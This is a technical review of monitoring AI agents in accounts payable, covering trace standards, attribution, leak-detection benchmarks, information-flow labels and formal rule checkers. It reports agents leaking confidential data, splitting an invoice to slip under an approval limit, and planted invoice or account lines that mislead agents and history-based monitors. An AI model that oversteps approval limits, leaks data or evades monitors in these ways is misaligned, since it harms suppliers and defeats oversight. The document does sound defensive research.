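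Records are also easier to join if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for monitoring data, including data from AI agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields in the record of a run for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model the harness requested, and the model that answered. The last field can reveal a model update if the developer changes the model's name. There is no field for the person behind the request, so the company has to add one.

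For each tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and an identifier for the call. Recording the arguments and results is optional, and prompts and outputs are also left out by default because they are often large and sensitive. With the default settings, the record of the photographer's case would show that the agent called the email tool successfully, but not the email's text or recipient, so no monitor could find the leak in it. The split payment would appear as two successful payments of unknown size.

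When a company turns on content recording, its log becomes a second copy of the suppliers' bank details. If engineers outside finance can read the log, the monitoring breaks the rule it is meant to enforce. OpenTelemetry suggests keeping the content in separate storage with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the record.

The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry tells existing monitoring tools to keep producing the older version by default, so two products that both follow the conventions may name the same field differently.

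When messages and system events share no identifier, software has to infer which ones belong together. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this on a single machine. It reads the messages between harness and model just before encryption and just after decryption, and records kernel events at the same time. To link an event to a message, it checks whether the agent's process or one it started caused the event, whether the event occurred within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the model's response, and whether the event contains details from the response, such as a file name or web address. A second language model then reviews the joined record. In one test the program merged 521 events into 37, and it slowed the agent by 2.9% on average. Zheng and colleagues tested it on a handful of cases and did not report how often it links an event to the wrong message.

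Matching by timing alone would cause enough errors to matter in accounts payable. If the agent makes 1,000 payments at random moments over an eight-hour day, about 17 of them (1.7%) will be ambiguous because a payment from another run falls in the same half-second window, compared with two violations a day. If two systems' clocks disagree and the company widens the window to two seconds, the number of ambiguous payments rises to about 67. Matching the amount and the account number as well would resolve most of these, but kernel records contain neither.

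Inference also fails when the effect comes much later. Suppose the agent writes its payments to a file in the morning and the company's banking software uploads the file at six in the evening. The agent's process did not start the banking software, and the time window closed hours earlier. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label to each exchange with the model and passes it on to whatever the agent touches, including files it writes, and then to any program that later opens those files. The banking software's connection would then be linked to the exchange that produced the file.

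The labels slowed three programming tasks by between 4.5% and 8%. Bao and colleagues ran only two case studies and did not measure how often a label spreads too far or gets lost, so the labels' accuracy is unknown. A label on a file also can't separate the payments inside it, so if 60 runs add to one payment file, the company still needs the invoice numbers to tell the payments apart.

Correctly linking two events may still not show whether data leaked. Datadog built an alert that linked a prompt that appeared to ask for data to be taken out with sensitive data in a tool's result during the same session. Levine and colleagues stress that the alert gave investigators a possible leak to look into, not proof that data had left. Proof required a further event, such as a reply that contained the data or a connection to a forbidden destination. They limited the alert to credentials and certain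 kinds of personal data because matches on things like email addresses were often routine. They report no figures for recall or false alarms. In accounts payable, an alert on every email that follows a look-up of bank details would fire hundreds of times a day.

### Attributing an action to an agent or a person

The payment system's log listed m.keller as the author of a payment that the agent made. If Keller also enters payments by hand, the company can't tell from the log which ones the agent made. An investigator may blame Keller for the agent's mistake, and Keller can blame the agent for their own. The company also doesn't know how many payments the agent made, a number it needs for the calculations about rare violations.

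This arrangement is common. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports a survey in which 31% of organisations let agents act under a person's identity and 43% used a shared service account, which hides the difference between one agent and another. Only 36% gave agents their own identity, and many organisations used several of these methods at once. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% in the same survey said they couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Aembit, which sells access controls for software, commissioned the survey.

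Levine and colleagues recommend recording three identities for each action: the person or service that started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account that the receiving system recognised. A company can collect these only for agents it knows about, and Datadog found that some of its own agents contacted model providers without going through the approved gateway. Some runs also have no person to record. Nobody asked the agent to pay the cleaning firm, because an incoming email started the run. The company has to decide in advance who is responsible for such runs, perhaps the manager in charge of the agent.

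*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes that the agent present a signed token with one field for the person who delegated the task and another for the agent. The payment system can then log "accounts-payable agent, on behalf of M. Keller", provided it reads and stores both fields.

Attribution gets harder when one agent passes work to another, and the second agent's messages can themselves leak data. Suppose the accounts-payable agent asks a second agent to look up the photographer's record. The supplier database logs a valid request from the second agent but has no record of the project manager's question. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for calls like this one, which come from a recognised identity but which nobody can connect to a task a person authorised. The paper traces the gap to logs in different formats, agents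 that drop or summarise the original task as they pass it on, and logs deleted before the investigation.

A company can measure its gap. *Auditable Agents* (2026) defines attribution completeness as the share of actions whose whole chain of responsibility can be recovered from the records. If the accounts-payable agent makes 4,000 tool calls in a day and the company can trace 3,400 of them back to a run and a responsible person, completeness is 85%. The other 600 are probably not a random sample. They may all have gone through a single old system, in which case a random audit of the traceable calls would reveal nothing about them.

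*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes grouping records by delegation, the act of giving an agent a task and the authority to carry it out. Once the chain is intact, an investigator could list everything the agent and its helpers opened while dealing with the project manager's question, which of them opened each item, and whether anything went outside the company. A complete chain shows under whose authority the agent acted, but someone else may have caused the action. If a line that an attacker put in an invoice makes the agent email out the supplier list, the records attribute the email to whoever delegated the task.

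The chain also stops at the company's edge. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that no standard ensures that different organisations' logs refer to the same events in compatible ways. If a supplier's agent sends the invoice and queries the payment, each company can reconstruct only its half of the exchange.

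## Experiments on detecting data leaks

Once a company has connected its records, it can find out where the photographer's account number went, but it still has to decide whether the number should have gone there. It can't decide from the number alone, because the same number belongs in a payment to the photographer but is a leak in an email to marketing.

### When a flow of information is a leak

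Most recent experiments define a leak using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to test office agents. It describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of data, and the terms on which it is shared, which in an office mostly means the purpose of sharing it.

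| | Payment | Email to marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Agent, for finance | Agent, for finance |
| Recipient | The bank | Project manager |
| Subject | Photographer | Photographer |
| Type | Account number | Account number |
| Purpose | Paying the photographer | Explaining a failed payment |

A flow of information violates contextual integrity if it breaks the norms of the setting where someone first shared the information. The photographer gave finance the number to get paid. The email is a leak because its recipient and purpose are different.

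To count leaks, a tester needs something more mechanical. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, give each test scenario a vault V, the set of sensitive fields that the agent can reach, and an allowed set A, the few fields that the task requires. A channel C is any route that data can take, such as the final answer or a message to another agent. A leak occurs when, for some field v that is in V but not in A,

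sim(v, content of C) > τ

Here sim measures how closely the channel's content expresses the field, and τ is a threshold, set at 0.72. The allowed set can differ between channels. For the project manager's question, the vault would hold everything in the photographer's record, and the allowed set for the reply might contain the photographer's name, the invoice date and the fact that the payment failed.

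The median vault in AgentLeak has 29 fields, and the task requires three of them. Two specialists in each domain, such as a healthcare compliance officer or a financial auditor, rated every item. An item entered the allowed set only if both thought the task at least probably required it.

### How the detectors work

The simplest detectors use pattern matching and exact matching, as data loss prevention (DLP) software already does. Exact matching avoids flagging long numbers that aren't real account numbers, but the detector has to store a copy of every real one. Both methods fail when the agent rewords the data.

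A canary is a made-up value that has no legitimate use. For example, the company might add a fictitious supplier with an invented account number to its database, then search outgoing mail for that number. False alarms are very unlikely, but a canary reveals only leaks of the planted record, so it would miss an agent that quotes the photographer's number.

Structured-field extraction finds text that looks like names, dates, card numbers or diagnosis codes, and may verify it, for example by calculating a card number's check digit. The company can then compare the results with the allowed set. This method can wrongly flag harmless text that has the same structure. El Yagoubi and colleagues give the example of a ticket number, TIC-987-65-4321, that resembles an American social security number.

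Detectors based on semantic similarity convert the protected field and the outgoing text into lists of numbers and measure how close the two lists are. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so these detectors can catch rewording. However, a sentence that refuses to disclose an account number may score almost as high as one that discloses it.

The last option is to have a language model judge whether a text discloses something it shouldn't. A judge can consider the recipient and recognise a refusal, but it is slower, costs money for every text, and makes errors that are hard to predict.

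El Yagoubi and colleagues compared combinations of these methods on 1,000 labelled trace segments. Their judge outputs a similarity score, and they apply the 0.72 threshold to it.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries | 8% | 0% |
| Canaries and structured fields | 18% | 0.2% |
| Language-model judge | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

The last row is puzzling because the combined detector can't raise fewer false alarms than the judge alone if it flags whatever any of its parts flags. Elsewhere the paper gives 4.8% as the judge's own false-positive rate, so the small differences between the last two rows are unreliable, but the gap between 18% and 93% is far too large for this to matter. On a separate set of 200 pieces, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.85 cut the false-positive rate from 12.4% to 1.2% but also lowered recall from 97% to 79%. Even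 a false-positive rate of 4.8% would give the accounts-payable company about 48 false alarms a day.

### Paraphrases, summaries, translations and images

Suppose the agent discloses the photographer's details without copying them. The table gives four ways in which this could happen.

| Form | Example | What is likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "It's the joint account at the savings bank in Lyon" | Patterns, exact matches, canaries |
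| Summary | "Two of our freelancers have money trouble" | The same, and often similarity scores |
| Translation | The record's notes, in German | Exact matches on words, and judges tuned only on English |
| Image | A screenshot of the supplier's record | Every detector that takes only text |

Paraphrase is the best-documented of these. Of the 226 leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted by detection method, canaries found 18, structured fields 24, and the judge the other 184. The agents had typically reworded the information, for example by writing that a balance exceeded $50,000 instead of giving the figure. This breakdown covers only a small part of the leaks, which occurred in more than 3,000 of the study's traces.

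A summary can disclose something that no single field contains. *MNC* (2026), which proposes rules for messages between agents, reports that removing sensitive text and restricting access to individual facts did not stop a reader from inferring a good deal. A detector that compares the message with one field at a time cannot match such a disclosure to any field.

Pattern matching can still find an account number after a record is translated, because the digits stay the same, but it can miss a note about a divorce or an unpaid tax bill. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found that models that reason in English sometimes reproduced German, French or Italian records in translation. El Yagoubi and colleagues tuned and tested their judge only in English, so its 93% recall may not hold for a company that works in several languages.

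The experiments didn't test images either. A text detector can't find anything in a screenshot until other software has extracted the words, and if that software misreads even one digit, an exact match will fail.

Agents can also disclose part of a field, such as the bank and the last four digits. In *Loose Lips*, a study of conversations between two agents, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) count a disclosure as full only if a message states every component of an item, and most of their published rates exclude partial disclosures. A company that wants to detect partial disclosures has to tell its judge to count them.

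### Leaks between agents

AgentLeak's main experiment measured where leaks occur when two agents share a task. It used 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and general corporate work. Half are ordinary tasks and half include an attack. Five models each attempted every scenario, which produced 4,979 traces and 21 failed runs. In each trace, the model did the task once as a single agent and once as a pair, in which a coordinator passes work to a second agent. The researchers checked the pair's final output, the messages between the two agents, and their shared memory.

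Data leaked through the final output in 27.2% of traces, through messages between agents in 68.8% and through shared memory in 46.7%. At least one channel leaked in 68.9% of traces. The single agent, which has no other agents to message, leaked data in 43.2% of its final outputs, so splitting the work between agents led to fewer leaks in the final output but moved more data around internally.

| Model | Leak in final output | Leak in messages | Clean output, leak inside |
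|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

In El Yagoubi and colleagues' experiment, an audit of final outputs alone would miss about 61% of the traces that leaked data. Of the 4,979 traces, about 3,430 leaked somewhere, and 2,076 of those leaked internally but had a clean final output. The paper concludes that such an audit misses 41.7% of violations, but this figure is too low because it divides the 2,076 by all traces, including those with no leak. A monitor that read only the messages would have caught nearly every leaking trace, since the messages leaked in 68.8% of traces and anything at all leaked in 68.9%.

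AgentLeak defines leaks strictly, which affects how serious the leaks it reports are. It counts any unnecessary sharing inside the system, even between two agents that work for the same department. If the accounts-payable agent forwards the photographer's whole record to a helper that needs only the invoice date, AgentLeak records a leak. For the company, this is a leak only if its rules bar the helper from having the record. El Yagoubi and colleagues say they measure only breaches of data minimisation (the principle of sharing no more than a task needs), not actual breaches of confidentiality. They argue that unnecessary copies still add risk, because someone may log them, keep them too long or steal them.

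*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, points out that a message between agents from different organisations leaves the company, which strengthens the case for a strict standard. Longer conversations also leaked more in experiments by Sharma and colleagues, with up to three times as much leakage over six turns as over one, though they tested only fairly small open models.

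The 68.8% figure is also a poor forecast for any particular company. In smaller tests of four popular harnesses, without attacks, El Yagoubi and colleagues found leaks in the messages of only 28% to 35% of runs. The attacks in the main experiment can't explain this difference, as they suggest, because messages leaked in 69.3% of traces even in its ordinary scenarios. Something else about the set-up must account for the twofold difference. The experiments also used old models, mostly from 2024, although they ran from October 2025 to January 2026.

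Data that agents send to outside tools is a clearer concern. In a test of 100 scenarios per model, the AgentLeak agents passed unnecessary sensitive data to external tools in 62% to 86% of cases. *ToolMinimize* (2026) tested three models on 20 tasks and found that 81% to 88% of their tool calls contained private data the task did not need. An instruction to protect privacy reduced this to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama. A gateway could inspect these calls, but a filter on final answers could not. In another AgentLeak test, such a filter cut leaks in the output from 48% to 1% but left leaks inside the system at 31%.

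### Leaks in reasoning text

Many models generate reasoning text before they answer. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models the profile of an invented person and asked whether to share one item, such as the person's age, for a purpose such as booking a restaurant table. They instructed the models to write a placeholder instead of the real value while reasoning. Most of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of cases or fewer, and the best model did so in about 5%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the reasoning texts contained real personal data.

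When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers without a leak rose by about ten percentage points, but the share of reasoning texts that used private data rose by about twelve. Models also sometimes continue reasoning in the answer itself. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 declined to give a user's age, then stated it while reasoning in the answer.

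*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests whether agents piece together a sensitive conclusion from scattered fragments. Turning reasoning on reduced the leak rate in final answers from 89.4% to 81.4%, but some leaks appeared only in the reasoning. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* found such reasoning-only leaks in 3% to 49% of complete replies. With the open model Qwen3 8B, reasoning lowered the share of replies that leaked in the answer from 55% to 42%, which would look like an improvement if only answers were monitored, but 65% leaked in either the answer or the reasoning.

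A company that runs an open model itself may therefore have another copy of its suppliers' bank details in its traces, which it must protect. If a company rents a model whose developer encrypts the reasoning, its staff can't read the details there, but its monitor can't check for them either.

### Results on the models of 2026

Newer models still leak, but at very different rates. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, gave 15 agents everyday requests, such as sending a colleague a status update, and access to a calendar, messages and to-do lists that also held private items. On average, the agents leaked in 67.9% of the 117 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although both completed most of their tasks.

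An agent can also have a low leak rate because it attempts fewer tasks. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it declined to act in 41.9%. Among the scenarios it attempted, it leaked in 32.4% (18.8/58.1). Comparisons between agents should use this second rate, since an agent can lower the first by declining to act.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of results on current models, with 12 combinations of model and harness each run five times on each of 936 tasks. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks for an email updating a hiring manager on the candidates. The files contain a note from a background check about one candidate's old criminal record, which the manager has no right to see. An agent built on GPT-6 Astra included this information in the email. The table shows some of the results.

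| Model | Harness | Tasks leaked in one run | Tasks leaked at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The choice of harness alone changed Claude Opus 5's rate by 11 percentage points, which is useful to a company that can choose its harness but can't alter the model. All 12 agents completed more than 93% of the tasks, so measuring task completion doesn't detect leaks.

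The last column shows how much a single test run misses. But as with the success rates on τ²-bench, the risk is concentrated in certain tasks. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in five runs on 46% of tasks. If the risk had been the same for every task and independent between runs, that figure would have been 86%. A tester with a fixed budget will usually learn more from trying new tasks than from repeating old ones, though repetition did find leaks on another 13.6% of tasks.

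These percentages come from tasks designed or selected to cause leaks, so they don't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary work. Guo and colleagues rewrote requests to make oversharing tempting, for example by asking for the source's exact wording, and kept only the tasks on which another agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked. They also did not tell the agents which disclosures were forbidden, although a company can do so in its standing instructions. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that cause leaks, and advise readers to use their rates only to compare agents.

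Such instructions help. Goel and Gurevych had three agents state who the recipient was and what was appropriate for that recipient before writing. Among the tasks the agents attempted, the average leak rate fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of tasks in which they passed on everything required rose from 63% to 86%. A company can easily add this step without access to the model, but the agents still leaked information in roughly one in six attempted tasks, at least on tasks as tempting as these.

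Leak rates also varied widely with the type of data. Averaged over the 12 agents, Guo and colleagues found that credit-card details leaked in 17.1% of cases and social security numbers in 29.4%, against 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. Pattern-based DLP is therefore strongest on the data that agents already protect best. Its usual position at the company's edge may be a similar drawback, because Fu and colleagues, who tested models from 2024 and 2025, found that agents generally leaked less to outsiders than to coworkers. GPT-5 leaked in 17% of cases when writing to an outsider and in 36% when writing to a superior.

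Language-model judges did well in these studies. Guo and colleagues' judge agreed with a human reviewer on 46 of 50 tasks, but it had a list of the protected items and the people who must not receive them. The researchers credit much of its accuracy to that list, which a company's monitor usually lacks. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model, without such a list, remove anything inappropriate from each message before it was sent. The share of scenarios with leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages that contained everything required also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter had too little information about the task to distinguish necessary details from unnecessary ones.

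### Following the data with labels

Information-flow tracking avoids having to interpret text. It labels data when the agent reads it, carries the label over to whatever the agent produces, and checks the label before anything leaves. The method is decades old in ordinary software. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes how it works for agents.

Suppose each label lists the people who may read the data. The photographer's record carries the label "finance". The project manager's email carries "finance and marketing". Once both are in the agent's prompt, nobody can tell which of them influenced a given sentence of the reply, so the reply may go only to people who appear on both lists:

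readers of the reply = readers of the record ∩ readers of the email = finance

Before each tool call that sends data out, a fixed rule checks whether every recipient is on the list. The project manager isn't, so the harness blocks the email. The rule ignores wording, so it works equally well on a paraphrase, a summary, a translation or an image. It also returns the same result for the same labels and recipients, however much the model's behaviour varies.

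But the rule would also block a reply saying only that the bank returned the payment. Once the agent opens the record, every later message in that run carries the finance label, so the agent can no longer write to marketing about anything. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this label creep. They simulated systems of agents and found that the loss of usefulness depended strongly on how the agents were connected and which tools each one had. Better design reduced the loss but could not eliminate it. They conclude that such systems also need declassification, a controlled way to remove a label. For example, the company might let the agent tell anyone who asks about their own invoice that the payment failed.

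Two systems, FIDES and CaMeL, limit the spread of labels by dividing the work between two models. One plans the task and calls the tools but receives only a reference to the risky material, while the other reads the material but can't act. The planner could have the second model extract a yes or no (has the payment failed?) and put the answer in a standard email. Both systems divide the work mainly to keep an attacker's text away from the planner. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) explains that, in its tests, FIDES hid untrustworthy data from the planner but not data that was merely confidential. Opening the photographer's record would therefore still restrict everything the planner wrote afterwards.

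Blocking data reduces the number of tasks agents complete, by an amount that depends on how finely the rule distinguishes between data. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a simpler method related to label tracking, a program that removed every field outside the allowed set from messages between agents and from shared memory. Over 120 scenarios, it reduced leaks inside the system from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. When they blocked all sensitive data between agents in 50 other scenarios, completion dropped to between 35% and 65%. A finance department may well accept a loss of about five percentage points, but the larger losses would mean people redoing much of the agents' work by hand.

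The cheaper result relied on a correct list of allowed fields for every scenario, which most companies don't have. Researchers face the same difficulty. The FIDES researchers tested their system on tasks that came without labels, so they inferred the confidentiality labels from the task descriptions. They marked a field as untrustworthy if at least one of the test attacks targeted it. This works in an experiment, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

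Labels can cover too little or too much. If the photographer once emailed the account number to the project manager, an agent that finds the unlabelled copy in a mailbox can send it anywhere. If the company labels the whole mailbox "finance" to be safe, the agent can hardly answer any email. People also disagree about which label is right. A reviewer checked 157 items that Guo and colleagues had marked as protected and agreed with 94.3% of them. In one disagreement, the reviewer thought a hotel's staff could reasonably learn some of a guest's preferences. At that rate, a reviewer would disagree with one or two labels in a supplier's record with 26 protected fields.

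A list of permitted readers also leaves out why information is shared. If a colleague in finance asks the agent for the photographer's account number to settle a private debt, the rule allows the email because the colleague is on the list.

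## Experiments on detecting broken rules

Many company rules require actions to happen in a certain order, such as approval before payment, whereas a list of permitted readers controls where data may go. A monitor can check rules about order only by comparing an action with earlier ones.

### Why checking each step fails

Suppose the harness blocks any single payment above €10,000 unless someone has approved it. An invoice for €12,000 arrives, and the agent splits it into two payments of €6,000. Both are under the limit, so the harness allows them, although nobody approved the invoice.

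Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe runs like this one, in which every step passes its own check but the run breaks the rule. They argue that making a single-step monitor more accurate doesn't help, because no single step contains enough information to reveal the violation. Three of the four authors have email addresses at a company and may have a product to sell, but their argument rests on logic. They add that the right fix depends on where the quantity limited by the rule changes. Here that quantity is the total paid on an invoice, which changes with every payment, so the payment tool is a sensible place for the check if it can look up the total.

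Rules that depend on what happened earlier in a run are common. Kang and colleagues sorted the 121 requirements in the written policies of τ²-bench, a customer-service test. A program could check only 15 of them from the arguments of one tool call. The other 106 depended on the earlier conversation or on the results of earlier calls, and 30 of these 106 also required steps in a particular order.

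### The approval rule as a formula

In words, the rule is that a person must approve any invoice above €10,000 before the agent pays any part of it. A program needs something more exact, starting with three kinds of event:

- invoice(i, a): invoice number i arrives, for amount a
- approval(i): a person approves invoice i
- payment(i, p): the agent pays amount p towards invoice i

The following formula describes a violation:

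payment(i, p) ∧ ◆(invoice(i, a) ∧ a > 10,000) ∧ ¬◆approval(i)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ◆ means "now or at some earlier point". So a violation occurs when the agent makes a payment towards an invoice for more than €10,000 that nobody has yet approved.

This notation is metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). "Temporal" refers to operators like ◆, and "first-order" to variables such as i, which stand for data in the events. "Metric" means a rule can include time limits. For example, ◆[0, 30 days] approval(i) would ignore approvals more than 30 days old.

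To apply the formula, a checker reads the events in order and keeps two lists, one of large invoices and one of approved invoices.

| Event | Large invoices | Approved invoices | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. invoice(81, 12,000) | 81 | none | Pass |
| 2. invoice(82, 15,000) | 81, 82 | none | Pass |
| 3. approval(82) | 81, 82 | 82 | Pass |
| 4. payment(81, 6,000) | 81, 82 | 82 | Violation |
| 5. payment(81, 6,000) | 81, 82 | 82 | Violation |

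The first three events pass because only a payment can break the rule. At event 4, the first payment, the checker finds invoice 81 on the list of large invoices but not on the list of approved ones, so it reports a violation. It does the same at event 5, the second payment. The verdict doesn't depend on the payment size, p, so splitting the invoice doesn't change it. If the harness holds each payment until the checker has finished, no money leaves the account.

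The shared variable i is essential because, without it, the formula would check only whether any approval had occurred, and both payments would have passed because of the approval for invoice 82.

If the payment system records the supplier but not the invoice number, the company needs a different rule, such as flagging unapproved payments to one supplier that total more than €10,000 within a week. This would catch the split invoice but also flag two genuine invoices of €6,000 each.

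### A formal checker on recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests MFOTL rules on two public collections of traces. In AgentDojo, agents handling banking, travel, email or chat encounter text planted to make them do something harmful. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of individually harmless tool calls that ends in a harmful one. The researchers used the recorded tool calls rather than running agents themselves. They converted the calls into events and gave them to MonPoly, an existing program that reports every point in a log where a formula detects a violation.

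The experiments used five general rules, each requiring approval before the agent takes one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. The software recognised these actions by keywords in the tools' names, such as "delete" or "transfer".

| Recorded runs | Number | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|---|
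| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, harmless runs | 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, attacks | 483 | 71.8% |

A false-positive rate of 29.3% would give the accounts-payable company about 290 false alarms a day. On the AgentDojo banking tasks, which are the closest to its work, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs.

The AgentDojo traces contain no approvals because the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. A rule against risky actions without approval therefore flags every risky action, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have reached the same verdicts. These results provide little evidence of how well the approval rule would work in a company that records its approvals. The collections also lack timestamps, so the researchers could test time limits only on logs they had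 written themselves.

A more informative test used history that the traces do contain. The researchers changed the money-transfer rule to flag a transfer only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in the account data. On the banking tasks, the rule's false-positive rate fell from 44% to 24%, while the share of successful attacks it flagged fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-positive rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs pooled from many models, the change removed 75 false alarms.

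An attacker can exploit a rule that relies on history. The researchers added one line, formatted like an account record, that named the attacker's account. The checker treated the account as a known recipient and stopped flagging 94% of the transfers it had caught. They fixed this by counting a recipient as known only if the name came back from a look-up the agent had made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and the checker caught as many attacks as before. In accounts payable, this version of the rule would ignore bank details that appear only in the text of an invoice. The rule would not help if the attacker had changed the supplier database.

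The study also shows how a small error in translating tool calls into events can make a correct formula give wrong results. The software treated the letters "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. It found them in "slack", so adding or removing a user in the chat program Slack counted as an approval and suppressed later alarms. This affected 595 calls. After the researchers corrected this and a similar mistake with look-ups, the share of AgentDojo attacks flagged rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. A finance department could make the same kind of mistake if its software counted any reply from the approver's address, even an automatic out-of-office message, as an approval.

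Some violations leave no pattern in the sequence of tool calls. On a third collection, R-Judge, the rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones, because most of the harm was in the text, such as bad advice or private information. The photographer's account number in an email to marketing is also this kind of violation.

### Tether and its memory of earlier commands

The policy engine Tether tries out each command of a coding agent in an isolated copy of the file system. To take account of history, it uses information-flow tracking and labels every file on a scale from public to secret. It records the most sensitive label that has entered the agent's prompt and whether the agent has administrator rights.

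Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with three commands:

1. The agent uploads a public status report to a website. Tether allows it.
2. The agent copies a confidential inventory into the report. Tether allows this too, but the report now carries the inventory's label.
3. The agent repeats the upload command from step 1, word for word. Tether blocks it because the report is now confidential.

A monitor that judged each command separately would have to treat the two uploads alike. Tether can distinguish them because it traces what a command does to files and network connections and translates this into 11 basic actions, such as read, copy and upload. Each action has a fixed effect on the labels. The label follows the inventory even if the agent passes it through several temporary files before uploading it.

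The researchers wrote Tether's rules in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of the policy they used in their tests. One is that data labelled secret never leaves the local machine or network, however many actions the agent takes. The proofs assume that Tether has translated the commands into basic actions correctly, which no one has proved. To test the translation, the researchers generated random chains of file operations and compared Tether's verdicts with the known right answers.

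They also compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Auto Mode uses a language model to review commands before they run. They tested it with its default rules and with Tether's rules written into its instructions. The table combines results from two benchmarks.

| Monitor | Recall (344 attacks) | False-positive rate (1,590 harmless runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
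| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, Tether's rules | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Auto Mode did not apply the written rules reliably and sometimes allowed requests to websites that were not on the permitted list. Auto Mode and Tether also had different information, so the comparison doesn't test judgement alone. Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because the command line doesn't show what a script will do, whereas Tether runs the script in isolation and observes it.

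Tether's advantage also depends on how much false alarms matter. On the larger benchmark, Auto Mode with Tether's rules caught 98.6% of attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless runs, while Tether caught 100% and flagged 5.0%. At 1,000 runs a day, Auto Mode would raise about 17 false alarms and Tether about 50, so a company with two violations a day might reasonably prefer Auto Mode.

Two features of the test favour Tether. The test includes only runs in which Tether can trace every action, and Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other depend on the content of text or code, which no formal monitor can assess. They also refined their rules by running draft versions on benchmark traces, so the false-positive rate might be higher on new tasks. However, 50 of the 74 false alarms were edits to protected files that the task had not asked for, which many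 users would want to know about.

Tether cannot yet handle rules about amounts because it tracks labels but has no counters. For example, it cannot add up payments to a supplier. The researchers suggest adding counts and rate limits in future.

### A language model that tracks the procedure

Some rules are too vague to express as a formula. The telecom policy in τ²-bench, for example, requires an agent to try its best to solve a problem before transferring the customer to a human. A language model can at least attempt to judge whether the agent tried hard enough.

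PolicyGuide, built by Kang and colleagues, uses a language model to keep an agent on the required path. Before any runs, a model converts the written policy into a graph of steps, each with a condition for completing it, and people check the result. During a run, a separate model, the verifier, reads the conversation before each of the agent's replies to the user. It moves forward from the last step the agent had reached to the first step whose condition the agent has not met. The harness then passes the agent an instruction to complete that step. Ordinary software stores the agent's position in the graph, so the verifier does not have to work it out again each time.

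For the €12,000 invoice, the steps would be to read the invoice, compare the amount with the limit, ask for approval, receive it, and pay. If the agent tried to pay without approval, the harness would block the payment and the verifier would tell the agent to wait. But the harness blocks only one unauthorised call between two user messages, so an agent that ignored the instruction and tried again would succeed. PolicyGuide could also block the first of two €6,000 payments and allow the second. This matters in accounts payable, where an email from a supplier starts the run and there may be no user messages afterwards.

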